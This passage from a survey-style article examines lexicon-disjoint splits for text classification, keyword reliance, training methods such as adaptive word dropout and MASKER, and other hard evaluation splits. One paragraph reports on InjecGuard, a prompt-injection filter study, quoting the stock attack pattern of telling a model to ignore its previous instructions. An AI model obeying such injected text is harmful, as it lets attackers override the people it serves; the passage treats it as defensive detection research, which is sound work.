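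The separation is imperfect, however. "Recommender systems" is a training keyword for information retrieval, and "matrix factorization", a standard method for building such systems, is a test keyword.

A researcher could check for other differences by masking the keywords, then training a second classifier to tell training texts from test texts. If it succeeds, the two sides differ in more than their keywords, but this doesn't show how much those other differences lower accuracy. On the split of film review sentences where Larson and Shah found no loss of accuracy, such a classifier scored a test sentence above a training sentence 99.5% of the time. Züfle and colleagues looked for surface properties that predict how hard their own splits were, but found no clear one.

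Tuning can also widen the gap, because a validation set that shares words with the training set favours models that memorise those words. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* found this with word pairs. Sachan and colleagues don't describe how they decided when to stop training their networks.

### Is the split unfair to word-counting models?

A test built with the help of one model can be especially hard for that model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four datasets with each of 18 language models. Each time, they removed the test examples that simple classifiers could answer from that model's internal representations. On one dataset, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest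 model. Scores fell most for models that shared a base model with the filter, and the ranking of models changed with the choice of filter. Human annotators also disagreed on an unusually large share of the examples that remained.

The 2018 experiments used naive Bayes to choose the keywords, and then used naive Bayes and logistic regression to classify texts with the same kinds of n-grams. If the split is unfair to such models, they should have the largest gaps, but the evidence is mixed. Logistic regression has the largest gap on the abstracts and the IMDB reviews, and naive Bayes has the largest on ACL IMDB. However, naive Bayes has the smallest gap of all nine classifiers on the abstracts.

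Any unfairness should be milder than with the filtered datasets, because Sachan and colleagues used naive Bayes to select phrases, not to find texts it misclassified. A researcher could measure the effect by building a second split with keywords selected by another model and checking whether the same classifiers still have the largest gaps.

More generally, two tests of the same ability should give similar results. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, checked this for 18 splits of four datasets, most of them designed to test compositional generalisation. Most of the datasets involved turning sentences into database queries or logical formulas. They ranked six types of model on each split and compared the rankings by Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.22, and only 10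 of the 153 pairs of splits exceeded 0.7. Splits of the same dataset agreed more than splits based on the same idea of compositionality, and the choice of words in the data could change the conclusions.

The same calculation for the nine classifiers of 2018 gives correlations of 0.11 to 0.31 between the three lexicon-disjoint splits and 0.28 to 0.50 between the three random splits. These figures are rough because there are few classifiers and many of the differences between them are small, but they provide no evidence that the three lexicon-disjoint splits measure a single ability that some classifiers have and others lack.

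### Does the test measure composition?

A classifier can compose meanings well and still have a large accuracy gap. Someone who doesn't know the word "lugubrious" can't tell whether "far from lugubrious" is praise, even if they understand "far from". Similarly, a network that had learned exactly how "not" changes the meaning of a phrase would still fail on "not outstanding" if it had learned nothing about "outstanding".

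A high score also does not require composition. On the lexicon-disjoint split of ACL IMDB, logistic regression reaches 80.6% using only n-grams, compared with 83.1% for the BiLSTM. If the two classes are about equal in size, logistic regression scores 30.6 points above chance and the BiLSTM 33.1. DocVec makes almost no use of word order and reaches 82.8%. A classifier can therefore achieve most of the BiLSTM's score by adding up familiar cues, including ordinary words that were never on the keyword list.

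This doesn't prove that the BiLSTM works in the same way, because two classifiers with similar scores can be right about different texts. Given only the two accuracies, the BiLSTM could be right and logistic regression wrong on anywhere from 2.5% to 19.4% of the test reviews. To learn more, a researcher would have to read those reviews and check whether they depend on negation, contrast or other uses of word order.

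### How new are the new keywords?

The 2018 networks had some information about the test keywords before testing, because Sachan and colleagues computed the word vectors from the training and test texts together. They used the skip-gram method, which adjusts each word's vector to help predict the words around it. If "outstanding" and "fantastic" both often come before "performance", their vectors will be similar, and a network can treat one much like the other.

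Training on unlabelled test texts need not inflate scores on an ordinary test. In *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, Dubey (2024) continued training BERT and GPT-2 on either the unlabelled test texts or an independent sample from the same dataset, then fine-tuned them on 50 or 100 labelled examples. Averaged over 25 tasks, the unlabelled text from the independent sample raised accuracy by 2.2 to 6.3 points, depending on the setup. Using the test texts instead changed the average by less than half a point in either direction.

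That finding may not apply to a lexicon-disjoint split. Dubey's independent texts came from the same source as the test texts, so they probably contained much the same vocabulary, whereas the training side of a lexicon-disjoint split lacks each class's test keywords by design. A fairer check would recompute the vectors from the training texts only. Any test word without a vector would then start with random numbers, as a newly coined term would. If accuracy fell much further, the published gap would understate the difficulty of entirely new terms.

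For a pretrained language model, "unseen" can only mean unseen with a label from this dataset. The pretraining text almost certainly included material on optical flow, and it may have included film reviews with their star ratings. A small gap would then show that the model can use what it learned about familiar words in pretraining, but not how it would handle a term coined after its training.

### Controls for the other explanations

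Several inexpensive experiments would help to separate these causes. In the table, the "training side" and "test side" are the two parts of the lexicon-disjoint split:

| Control | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Train and test within the test side | How hard these texts are when their keywords and subjects are familiar |
| Match the random split for text length and number of keywords | The effect of short and keyword-free texts |
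| Swap the two sides | Whether one side is harder than the other |
| Mask the keywords in the random test set | How much an ordinarily trained classifier uses the selected keywords |
| Report accuracy by the number of seen keywords in each text | Whether the loss is confined to texts with new keywords |

If the published steps are complete, the lexicon-disjoint training set contains no keyword-free texts, so the training sets have to be matched as well as the test sets. In the earlier example, a matched random test set would also be 50% keyword-free, so accuracy would be 87.5% on both splits and the gap would disappear.

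Swapping the sides means training on the test side and testing on the training side, with the same number of training texts in both directions. If new keywords are the only problem, accuracy should drop by about the same amount either way. If accuracy is much higher after the swap, the original test side probably contained harder texts.

Masking is the most direct test of keyword reliance, because the classifier and the test texts stay the same except for the masked phrases. The researcher replaces each keyword in the random test set with a neutral placeholder. Any gap in a sentence might confuse a classifier, so the researcher also masks the same number of ordinary words in another copy of the test set. The extra drop in accuracy from masking keywords estimates how much the classifier depends on them. It could be larger than the drop from new keywords, because a placeholder lacks the useful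 word vector that a new keyword may still have.

Other researchers have divided test examples by their overlap with the training data. *Memorization vs. Generalization* (2021) did this for several language datasets, including one of film review sentences, to separate memorisation from generalisation. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues tested models that match images with text. Accuracy was highest on combinations fully seen in training, lower on partly unseen ones and lowest on fully unseen ones.

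For a lexicon-disjoint split, the texts with no keywords may be the most informative group. If accuracy on them falls from 80% on the random split to 74% on the lexicon-disjoint split, new keywords in the texts can't be the reason. The texts may be about a new subject, or the classifier may have learned too little about weaker cues from the training set.

It would also help to test human readers or a language model given instructions but no labelled examples, since they haven't learned from either side of the split. If their accuracy is also lower on the lexicon-disjoint test set, its texts are harder to classify regardless of the training data. The crossword researchers used a solver with hand-written rules for the same purpose.

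### Dividing the gap into parts

With the first of these controls, a researcher can divide the accuracy gap into two parts. Suppose a classifier gets these results, which are invented for illustration:

| Training texts | Test texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Random sample | 90% |
| Test side | Other texts from the test side | 86% |
| Training side | Test side | 80% |

The 86% is a ceiling, an estimate of how well the classifier can do on test-side texts after learning from similar ones. The gap is then

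90 − 80 = (90 − 86) + (86 − 80) = 4 + 6

Four points of the gap arise because the test-side texts are harder even with suitable training. The remaining 6 come from training on the other side of the split, where both the keywords and the subjects may differ.

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, use the same arithmetic for models that move between domains, such as from book reviews to airline reviews. In their terms,

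source drop = target drop + in-domain difference

The source drop is how far a model's accuracy falls between the old domain and the new one. The target drop is how far its accuracy on the new domain falls below that of a model trained on that domain. The in-domain difference is how much harder the new domain is than the old one when a model trains on it. In a study of more than 14,000 domain shifts, a harder domain often explained a large source drop. The in-domain difference accounted for about a third of the variation in the source drop in sentiment analysis with fine-tuned models, and for 83% in judging whether one sentence follows from another.

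The ceiling can even be lower than the accuracy on the lexicon-disjoint split. If it were 78% in the example, training on the other side would not have reduced accuracy, and harder texts would explain the whole 10-point gap. Calderon and colleagues found such cases in half of their tasks.

All three classifiers must learn from the same number of texts. The test side of ACL IMDB has about 26,000 reviews, so five-fold cross-validation would leave about 20,800 for training each time. The researcher should cut the other two training sets to the same size. Cross-validation also gives a ceiling prediction for every test-side review, so the 86% and the 80% would come from the same texts.

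To divide the remaining 6 points, the researcher can mask the keywords everywhere and repeat the last two tests. If the ceiling is now 83% and training on the other side gives 81%, the 2-point loss probably comes from differences in subject or other vocabulary, because neither classifier has any keywords to use. That leaves about 4 of the original 10 points for new keywords. This is an estimate, because it assumes that the effects add up, and some subject words may be keywords.

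Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a more formal method that needs only one trained model. Let P be the distribution of texts on the training side, Q the distribution on the test side, and S a shared distribution that gives most weight to texts common on both. Let e(P, x) and e(Q, x) be the model's expected error on text x with the label relation of each side. The rise in error from P to Q is the sum of three terms:

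- average of e(P, x) over S − average of e(P, x) over P
- average of e(Q, x) − e(P, x) over S
- average of e(Q, x) over Q − average of e(Q, x) over S

The first term is large if the test side has more of the hard texts that were already common in training. The second reflects changes in how texts relate to labels and should be close to zero if the covariate shift assumption holds. The third is the extra error on texts that were rare or absent in training. Cai and colleagues estimate S by training a classifier to tell the two sides apart and giving more weight to examples that it can't confidently assign to either side. New keywords and new subjects would both fall under the third term, so separating them would still require the masking experiment.

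If the test side is too small for a reliable ceiling, a researcher can fine-tune the classifier on a few test-side texts instead. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, did this to find out why models performed badly on deliberately difficult test sets. Fine-tuning one model on just 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap on tests with added negation or repeated words, so the original training data had probably lacked such examples. Fine-tuning barely helped on misspelled text, which suggests a weakness in the model itself. On a test of numerical reasoning, 100 examples closed the gap but lowered accuracy on the original data. Three simple rules were enough to answer over 80% of that test, so the model had probably learned similar rules rather than how to reason about numbers.

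With a lexicon-disjoint split, a classifier that quickly recovers its accuracy after fine-tuning on test-side texts might only have memorised the new keywords. Fine-tuning it only on test-side texts without keywords would prevent that memorisation. If this closed most of the gap, missing keywords would be an unlikely explanation for the gap.

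## Can training make a classifier depend less on keywords?

Training can make a classifier depend less on keywords, but so far only a little. Sachan and colleagues tested two methods that damage or remove keywords during training, so that the network must rely more on the rest of the text. The better method raised the BiLSTM's accuracy on the lexicon-disjoint splits by 2.6 to 3.7 points, but still left accuracy gaps of 5.2 to 18.1 points.

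### Replacing keywords with random vectors

The simpler method is keyword anonymisation, which has three steps:

1. Train a bag-of-words classifier on the training texts and collect the phrases that it scores highest. This resembles the first step of building the split, but it leaves out the test texts, which the researcher is not supposed to know yet.
2. Wherever one of these phrases occurs in a training text, replace one of its words, picked at random, with the placeholder "ANON".
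3. Give the placeholder a new random vector each time it occurs.

The phrase "fantastic movie" might become "ANON movie" in one review and "fantastic ANON" in another. The placeholder gets a new random vector each time, because the network could learn a fixed vector like any other word. However, the method hides only part of a longer phrase, so "fantastic ANON" still contains the more informative word.

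Sachan and colleagues illustrate the effect with an abstract about turbulence in the gas between stars. The ordinary BiLSTM misclassified it, and its activations concentrated on a few keywords. Anonymised training replaced "galactic disk" with "galactic ANON", for example. After this training, the BiLSTM classified the abstract correctly and its activations covered more of the surrounding words. This is one example, so the accuracy figures below are better evidence.

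### Dropping words with large gradients

The other method, adaptive word dropout, doesn't need a keyword list. At each training step, the network calculates a gradient for every word vector, which describes how small changes in that vector would affect the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce). For each word w, the program keeps A(w), the average length of this gradient over all the steps so far. It then drops the word from the training texts with probability

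P(w) = 1 − √(t / A(w))

where t is a constant, typically 0.001 or 0.0001. With t at 0.0001, the formula gives:

| Average gradient length A(w) | Probability of dropping the word |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 0.0004 | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 or less | 0 |

When a word's average is below t, the formula gives a negative number and the word is always kept. Raising t protects more words. With t at 0.001, a word with an average of 0.01 has a 68% chance of being dropped instead of 90%.

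Keywords tend to have large gradients because the prediction depends on them. If a network labels a review negative mainly because of "awful", a small change in that word's vector affects the loss much more than the same change in the vector for "the". The BiLSTM's design strengthens this tendency. It keeps only each unit's highest value across the text, so the gradient reaches the word vectors only through the positions that supplied those values.

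A(w) also depends on how common a word is, because the average includes steps in which the word didn't occur and its gradient was zero. Suppose a keyword has a gradient of length 0.5 whenever it occurs. If it occurs in 2% of the steps, its average is 0.01 and the program drops it 90% of the time. If it occurs in 0.08% of them, its average is 0.0004 and the program drops it half the time. The program therefore drops rare keywords less often, while a very common word can build up a high average from many small gradients, even if it is only weakly related to the class.

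### How much the two methods helped

Each cell gives the accuracy on the random split, then the accuracy on the lexicon-disjoint split, with the gap in brackets:

| Dataset | Plain BiLSTM | With anonymisation | With adaptive dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 67.8 → 46.5 (21.3) | 67.5 → 48.7 (18.8) | 67.2 → 49.1 (18.1) |
| IMDB reviews | 64.8 → 48.9 (15.9) | 62.8 → 51.4 (11.4) | 64.0 → 52.6 (11.4) |
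| ACL IMDB | 91.4 → 83.1 (8.3) | 89.7 → 84.1 (5.6) | 91.2 → 86.0 (5.2) |

Anonymisation narrows the gap between accuracy on the random split and accuracy with new keywords, but this overstates how much it helps. On ACL IMDB the gap narrows by 2.7 points, of which 1.7 come from lower accuracy on the random split and only 1.0 from higher accuracy with new keywords. Adaptive dropout narrows the same gap by 3.1 points, of which 2.9 come from higher accuracy with new keywords. Across the three datasets, it lowers accuracy on the random split by between 0.2 and 0.8 points.

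The improvement from adaptive dropout equals about 12% of the original gap on the abstracts, 23% on the IMDB reviews and 35% on ACL IMDB. It could not have reached 100% if part of the gap comes from harder texts or unfamiliar subjects, because hiding keywords addresses neither.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from hiding keywords rather than other words. Sachan and colleagues do not report a test that hid the same number of ordinary words. In the adaptive version, they also added a second kind of dropout to the word vectors, which may have helped by itself. On the abstracts, anonymisation raised the simpler LSTM's accuracy from 45.3% to 48.2% with new keywords, but also from 65.0% to 67.2% on the random split, where the keywords had appeared in training. This suggests that part of the benefit is general protection against overfitting, which any random noise in the training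 texts might provide.

### Training on unlabelled test texts

Sachan and colleagues also tried domain adaptation, which uses unlabelled texts from the test side to adapt a classifier to that side. In their adversarial version, a small second network learns to predict from the BiLSTM's representation of a text whether the text comes from the training or test side. The BiLSTM learns to classify texts while making that prediction difficult. A multi-task version adds a third task, restoring deliberately corrupted texts.

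Both versions did worse on the lexicon-disjoint splits than the plain BiLSTM:

| Method | Scientific abstracts | IMDB reviews | ACL IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 46.5 | 48.9 | 83.1 |
| Adversarial training | 45.1 | 47.3 | 82.2 |
| Multi-task training | 43.5 | 44.8 | 78.7 |

One possible reason is that the two sides may differ in subject as well as in keywords. If so, a network can remove information about which side a paper came from only by discarding information about its subject, which also helps to identify the class. But these were first attempts with little tuning, and Sachan and colleagues didn't try more complex methods, so the results don't rule out domain adaptation in general.

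### Learning keywords from their context

Moon and colleagues developed MASKER for classifiers built on BERT and similar language models. It selects an average of ten keywords per class, or only 20 in total when the classes are positive and negative reviews. It then adds two tasks to the usual training.

In the first task, the program hides each keyword in a text with a probability of 0.5, and the model has to predict the hidden keywords from the remaining words. For example, it might have to fill the blank in "____. I wanted my money back by the interval." The loss is

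L₁ = − sum of ln P(keyword | remaining text) over the hidden keywords

This loss is small if the model gives "awful" a high probability, which requires it to connect the word with the sort of text around it. Moon and colleagues also tried simply training the classifier on texts with hidden keywords, but that worked less well.

The second task does the reverse. The program hides each word that isn't a keyword with a probability of 0.9, and the model learns to give every class the same probability. If little more than "awful" remains, it should be unsure. With C classes and a predicted probability p(c) for each class, the loss is

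L₂ = sum over all classes of (1/C) × ln((1/C) / p(c))

With two classes, this is 0 when the model predicts 50% for each and 1.61 when it predicts 99% and 1%. In the tests on new domains, the full training loss was

L = classification loss + 0.001 × L₁ + 0.0001 × L₂

In the most widely quoted result, the model learned from food reviews and then classified film reviews. Ordinary BERT was 96.5% accurate on food reviews and 77.3% on film reviews, a gap of 19.2 points. MASKER had the same accuracy on food reviews but reached 85.6% on film reviews, which cut the gap to 10.9 points.

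About half of that improvement has nothing to do with keywords. MASKER also uses a different final layer, which makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. BERT with this layer but without the two extra losses was already 81.3% accurate on film reviews. (Moon and colleagues give its gap as 12.2 points, but their other figures imply that it scored 96.7% on food reviews, which would make the gap 15.4.)

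The choice of words may not matter much either. When Moon and colleagues used random words instead of keywords, with only one of the two losses, accuracy on film reviews was 84.6%. The full method, which uses attention-based keywords and both losses, scored just a point higher. With only one loss, attention-based keywords did worse than random words (79.3% and 82.1%), while keywords chosen by frequency did slightly better with one of the losses (85.3%) and worse with the other (80.9%). Moon and colleagues report no run with random words and both losses, which would have been the fairest comparison.

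The improvement was also much smaller, between 0.7 and 2.7 points on new domains, for models trained on film reviews or on single sentences from them. Moon and colleagues didn't test MASKER on a lexicon-disjoint split. Food and film reviews differ in subject and style but share many words of praise and complaint, so their result doesn't show how well MASKER would work with new keywords.

### Newer methods without a keyword list

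Some later methods look for training examples that go against the usual cues. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, first train a very small language model and assume that the examples it gets wrong are ones where simple cues fail. They then train the main model, and whenever it processes an easy example, they mix in the representation of a hard example with the same label:

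z = (1 − λ) · f(easy) + λ · f(hard)

Here f is the model's internal representation of a text, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. The model then classifies the mixture, in which the simple cue is weaker.

For BERT trained on film review sentences, this raised accuracy on sentiment data from other sources from 87.2% to 90.1%. It also helped larger models. Average accuracy over five difficult tests with pairs of sentences rose from 70.8% to 77.3% for a version of T5 with three billion parameters, and from 64.3% to 70.0% for a large version of GPT-2. Accuracy on ordinary test data fell slightly, by an average of 0.4 points for BERT on three datasets.

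Another approach, invariant risk minimisation, trains on two or more sources of data and penalises a classifier if the same rule isn't best for all of them. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested it with a small language model whose internal weights they kept fixed. One experiment used film reviews with added actor names, a set-up from *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025). Morgan Freeman's name usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. The names matched the label every time in one training source and 85% of the time in the other.

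| Training | Accuracy, no added name | Accuracy, matching name | Accuracy, misleading name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 | 87.0 | 57.4 |
| Invariant, strong penalty | 71.6 | 72.6 | 67.1 |

The strong penalty made the classifier much less dependent on the names, but it lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on reviews without an added name. A weaker penalty raised overall test accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%, but most of the dependence remained.

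This method probably wouldn't help much on a lexicon-disjoint split. It removes cues whose meaning changes from one source to another, such as the actor names. "Awful" suggests a bad review in almost any source, so the penalty doesn't train the classifier to ignore it.

### When keywords are legitimate evidence

That difference between "Adam Sandler" and "awful" raises a serious objection to this training. Reviewers write "awful" because they disliked the film, so a classifier that relies on the word is using good evidence. Training it to rely less on the word could discard that evidence.

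Moon and colleagues make this point about a rival method, which first trains a biased model on texts containing keywords and then a second model to correct it. This method lowered BERT's accuracy from 96.5% to 94.8% on food reviews and from 92.5% to 90.3% on film review sentences. They argue that MASKER avoids this loss because it adds context without removing the keywords. After training with MASKER, the most influential words still included terms like "astonishing", while ordinary BERT gave more weight to words tied to a particular domain, such as "moonlight".

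Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, tried to limit the damage by hiding words less often. Their basic method finds the three most influential words in each text and trains BERT to make similar predictions with and without them. They warn that this could hide "excellent" in "The movie I saw last night is so excellent", removing most of the meaning. A gentler version is more likely to hide the words when a simple model can confidently guess the label from those words alone. On a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, always hiding the words lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 83.9%, while the gentler version kept it at 84.5%. The gentler version also did better on a harder test set, at 68.6% against 67.4%.

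In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested whether BERT depended on words associated with a class. They had a language model remove each word from a set of texts without changing the meaning, then measured how much BERT's predictions changed. For film reviews, none of the eight word patterns they could test had a significant effect, and training against them left accuracy about the same (92.1% before, 91.9% or 92.0% after, depending on the method). BERT may still depend on sentiment words as a group, because the edited reviews kept their meaning and so presumably still contained other words of praise or complaint.

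The results were very different for toxic comments, where some of the cues are names of social groups. These words appear often in abusive comments but don't make a comment abusive. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained the final layer on data that balanced such cues across the labels. The lowest accuracy on any group of comments rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Suppressing a word is easier to justify when the word has no real connection with the label. *Robust Language Identification for Romansh Varieties* (2026), for example, replaces names with a placeholder in training texts because a person's name is poor evidence of which variety of Romansh a text is written in.

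Many keywords fall between these extremes. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, studied filters for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text to take control of a language model. "Ignore" is a useful warning sign because many attacks tell the model to ignore its previous instructions, but it also appears in harmless questions about ignoring a warning in a program. Li and Liu compared two ways of reducing false alarms:

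| Training | Harmless texts with trigger words, correctly passed | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 64.3% | 76.0% |
| Standard method against shortcuts | 86.7% | 65.5% |
| Retraining with harmless examples | 87.3% | 77.4% |

The standard method reduced false alarms but missed many more attacks, as the objection predicts. For the other approach, Li and Liu fed each item in the model's vocabulary to the filter by itself and noted which ones it labelled as attacks. They then had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences containing those items and retrained the filter from scratch. The filter could still use "ignore" as evidence of an attack, but it now had examples of harmless uses of the word.

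*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies this idea on a much larger scale to a safety filter built on the language model Qwen3.5. For every category of harmful request, its training data includes harmless requests with the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose. This approach works best when a keyword often appears in both classes. It would be hard to write many natural positive reviews that call a film "awful", and a classifier trained on them might become worse at classifying real reviews.

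For ordinary reviews and abstracts, the 2018 figures allow a rough estimate of when the loss of evidence is worth accepting. Suppose a share q of future texts resemble the lexicon-disjoint test set and the rest resemble the random one. A method pays off if its gain on the first group outweighs its cost on the second, which happens when

q > cost / (cost + gain)

For adaptive dropout, the break-even share is about 19% on the abstracts, 18% on the IMDB reviews and 6% on ACL IMDB. For anonymisation, it is about 12%, 44% and 63%. The estimate is rough because the classifiers for the two splits learned from different texts. Still, it suggests that adaptive dropout could be worthwhile even if most new texts contain familiar keywords, while anonymising film reviews makes sense only if a large share of them contain no familiar keywords.

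## How does this test compare with other hard splits, and do any predict performance on new text?

Many other splits are harder than a random one, and they usually separate the training and test sets by something broader than keywords. Some predict performance on new text better than a random split does, but not consistently. None of the studies below tested whether a lexicon-disjoint split predicts performance on new text.

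### What each split keeps apart

The simplest alternative is to split by length. Søgaard and colleagues put roughly the longest 10% of sentences in the test set, so every test sentence was longer than any training sentence. They also tried representing each text as a point in space and looking for training and test sets with a large Wasserstein distance between them, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set would have to move to match the other. Finding the split with the largest distance is too slow, so they picked a text at random and put its nearest neighbours in the test set.

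Züfle and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to detect hate speech, then grouped texts that the model represented similarly. Their harder splitting method, Closest-Split, starts the test set with the cluster farthest from all the others, then adds neighbouring clusters and texts until the test set holds 10% of the data.

*Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) describes a method that searches directly for a split that makes a model fail. One program divides the data in two, and another trains on the first part and tries to classify the second. If the task is to tell samoyeds (white dogs) from polar bears, the search could put the few polar bears photographed on grass in the second part.

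The Splytters library from Larson and Shah collects 31 splitting methods. Fourteen aim for hard test sets, and the rest produce easy test sets, matched sets or baselines. None uses keywords, but one keeps each group of texts on the same side of the split, so a researcher could use it for a lexicon-disjoint split by treating each connected component as a group.

| Split | What goes into the test set | What a low score suggests |
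|---|---|---|
| Lexicon-disjoint | Texts without the training keywords of their class | Reliance on those keywords, or differences in subject |
| Length | The longest texts | Trouble with long texts |
| Wasserstein distance | Texts from one region of the data | Trouble with some unfamiliar kind of text |
| Internal clusters | Texts that a fine-tuned model represents alike | A blind spot that someone still has to identify |
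| Minority labels | Texts whose label is unusual among similar texts | Reliance on cues that usually work |
| Learned split | Whatever the model fails on | A weakness that someone still has to identify |

Among hard splits, a lexicon-disjoint split is one of the easier to interpret, because anyone can read the keyword lists. Splits based on clusters may be hard to interpret even after reading the texts. Züfle and colleagues examined the topics of their clusters by hand and found no consistent explanation for the failures.

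### Failure on hate speech

Züfle and colleagues tested four language models on two datasets. The first has 22,317 Reddit comments, of which 23.5% are hate speech. All four models had an F1 of about 82 out of 100 for the hate class on a random split, but mostly between 0 and 25 on Closest-Split. The second dataset, HateXplain, has 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, labelled hateful, offensive or normal. On this dataset, macro F1 fell by around 36 points, to the level of random guessing or below.

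Züfle and colleagues checked whether the low score came from a training set too poor to learn the task from. Before making the split, they set aside a random 10% of the HateXplain posts. On these posts, models trained on Closest-Split scored about as well as models trained on a random split, so they had learned to detect hate speech in general and failed mainly on the kinds of post missing from their training set. The researchers ran this check only on HateXplain, so it doesn't cover the Reddit results.

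The same check would be useful for a lexicon-disjoint split, where every training text may contain a keyword. A researcher could set aside a random sample of film reviews before choosing the keywords. If a classifier trained on the split's training set also did badly on this sample, the accuracy gap would partly reflect what was missing from that training set.

A normal score on the independent sample doesn't rule out every other explanation. Only about a tenth of the independent posts would resemble the Closest-Split test posts, so a 36-point loss on those would lower the overall score by about 4 points. The check also doesn't show whether the test posts would be hard for any model. In one of the splits, they came from a region between the normal and hateful posts, where the labels were mixed. Measuring that difficulty would require training a model on similar posts, as in the ceiling test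 described earlier.

The clusters produced comparably hard splits only when they came from a model fine-tuned on the task. Keywords are also chosen for their connection with the label, so separating them should matter more than separating arbitrary words. A split built with one model was also hard for the other three, though slightly less so. This makes it more plausible, though not certain, that a keyword list from naive Bayes can be a fair test for other classifiers.

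### How much of the difficulty is vocabulary?

To find out what made Closest-Split hard, Züfle and colleagues compared the fall in F1 with several properties of each split. These are the correlations, where a positive number means that splits with more of the property had larger falls:

| Property | Reddit | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between test and training texts | 0.24 (not significant) | −0.51 |
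| Rare words in the test set | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.44 |
| Length of test texts | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Keyword categories under-represented in training | 0.47 | 0.32 |

Word overlap compares each test text with the most similar training text, ignoring very common words. The keywords in the last row are terms that the datasets' creators used to find possible hate speech. A category counts as under-represented if less than half of its occurrences are in the training set, which holds 90% of the texts.

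Vocabulary therefore explains part of the difficulty. The squared correlation, which is the share of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, is 26% for word overlap on HateXplain. For the keyword categories, it is 22% on Reddit and 10% on HateXplain. Even these shares may be too high, because the calculation included random splits with a fall of zero. Including them means that any property that differs between random and hard splits will show some correlation, whether or not it causes the difficulty.

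The keyword result is more relevant here because it was significant on both datasets and nobody designed these splits around keywords. But most of the variation remains unexplained, so a lexicon-disjoint split would probably miss many of the weaknesses that Closest-Split exposes.

### A different test set is not always harder

Larson and Shah compared splitting methods on several tasks, using a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model. The table shows how many points of balanced accuracy the classifier lost on three of these tasks, compared with a random split. TREC contains questions sorted by the kind of answer they need, SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, and AG News contains news articles sorted by subject.

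| Splitting method | TREC | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts farthest from the average | 35.5 | 29.1 | 25.8 |
| Minimum cut | 36.1 | 0.0 | 32.7 |
| Minority labels, enlarged with nearby texts | 34.1 | 10.5 | 33.2 |
| Whole clusters | 13.4 | 6.8 | 13.4 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Minimum cut links similar texts in a graph and divides it where the links are weakest. On TREC, it produced the largest drop in performance on any of the text classification tasks, from 87.2% to 51.1%. On SST-2, it produced no drop, even though a classifier could tell the two sides apart almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.995, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The sides differed in sentence length, which hardly affected the sentiment classifier.

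The last row shows the same thing. Its method tries to maximise the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how different two sets are, yet accuracy barely fell on two of the three tasks. A split is hard only if the training and test sets differ in something the classifier needs. Length mattered little for sentiment, whereas the 2018 split separates phrases that researchers chose because they indicate the label.

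A splitting method's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. When Larson and Shah varied the number of clusters in the minority-label method from 5 to 200, the loss changed by a median of 15.9 points across 12 text, image and audio datasets. The gaps that Sachan and colleagues found may likewise depend on the length of their keyword lists.

There are so many methods that a researcher could also pick whichever split makes a model look bad. Larson and Shah recommend always reporting the random-split result, along with the method, settings and random seeds. For a lexicon-disjoint split, the settings would include the scoring formula, the number of keywords and the minimum size of the test set.

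### When whole texts repeat

In some datasets, training and test texts share far more than keywords. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, Gupta (2026) studied programs that assign commodity codes to purchases by the states of California and Washington. Organisations keep buying the same things, so when either state's records were split at random, about 61% of test purchases had a description that also appeared in training.

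On the Californian data, a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, assigned the right code to 54.0% of the purchases with familiar descriptions and 29.6% of those with new ones. This suggests that new descriptions lower accuracy by 24.4 points, but overall accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, from 43.8% to 40.4%, when Gupta repaired the split by keeping all purchases with the same description in either the training set or the test set.

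Part of the reason is that the random-split score was already an average over both groups. DistilBERT trained on a sample of the training purchases, and 58.2% of the test purchases had a description in that sample:

0.582 × 54.0 + 0.418 × 29.6 = 43.8

The two tests also differ in which descriptions are new to the classifier. If a description occurs 50 times, a random split will almost certainly put at least one copy in training, so the new descriptions in a random test set are mostly for one-off purchases, which may be unusual items. In the repaired split, common purchases can also be new, and these seem to be easier to classify. Gupta also points out that the repaired test set still shares words and brand names with the training set, and that the training set becomes more varied.

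A rough calculation shows how large the second effect could be. If the mix of purchases and the 29.6% accuracy on one-off purchases stayed the same, DistilBERT would need about 48.2% accuracy on the others to reach 40.4% overall. Losing the exact copies would then lower accuracy on those other purchases by about 6 points, and most of the 24.4-point difference would come from one-off purchases being harder.

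The same problem would arise if someone took a random test set and compared the film reviews that contain familiar keywords with those that contain unfamiliar ones. The reviews with unfamiliar keywords might be unusual in other ways, such as being about obscure films. A lexicon-disjoint split avoids some of this problem because it can make common keywords unfamiliar too.

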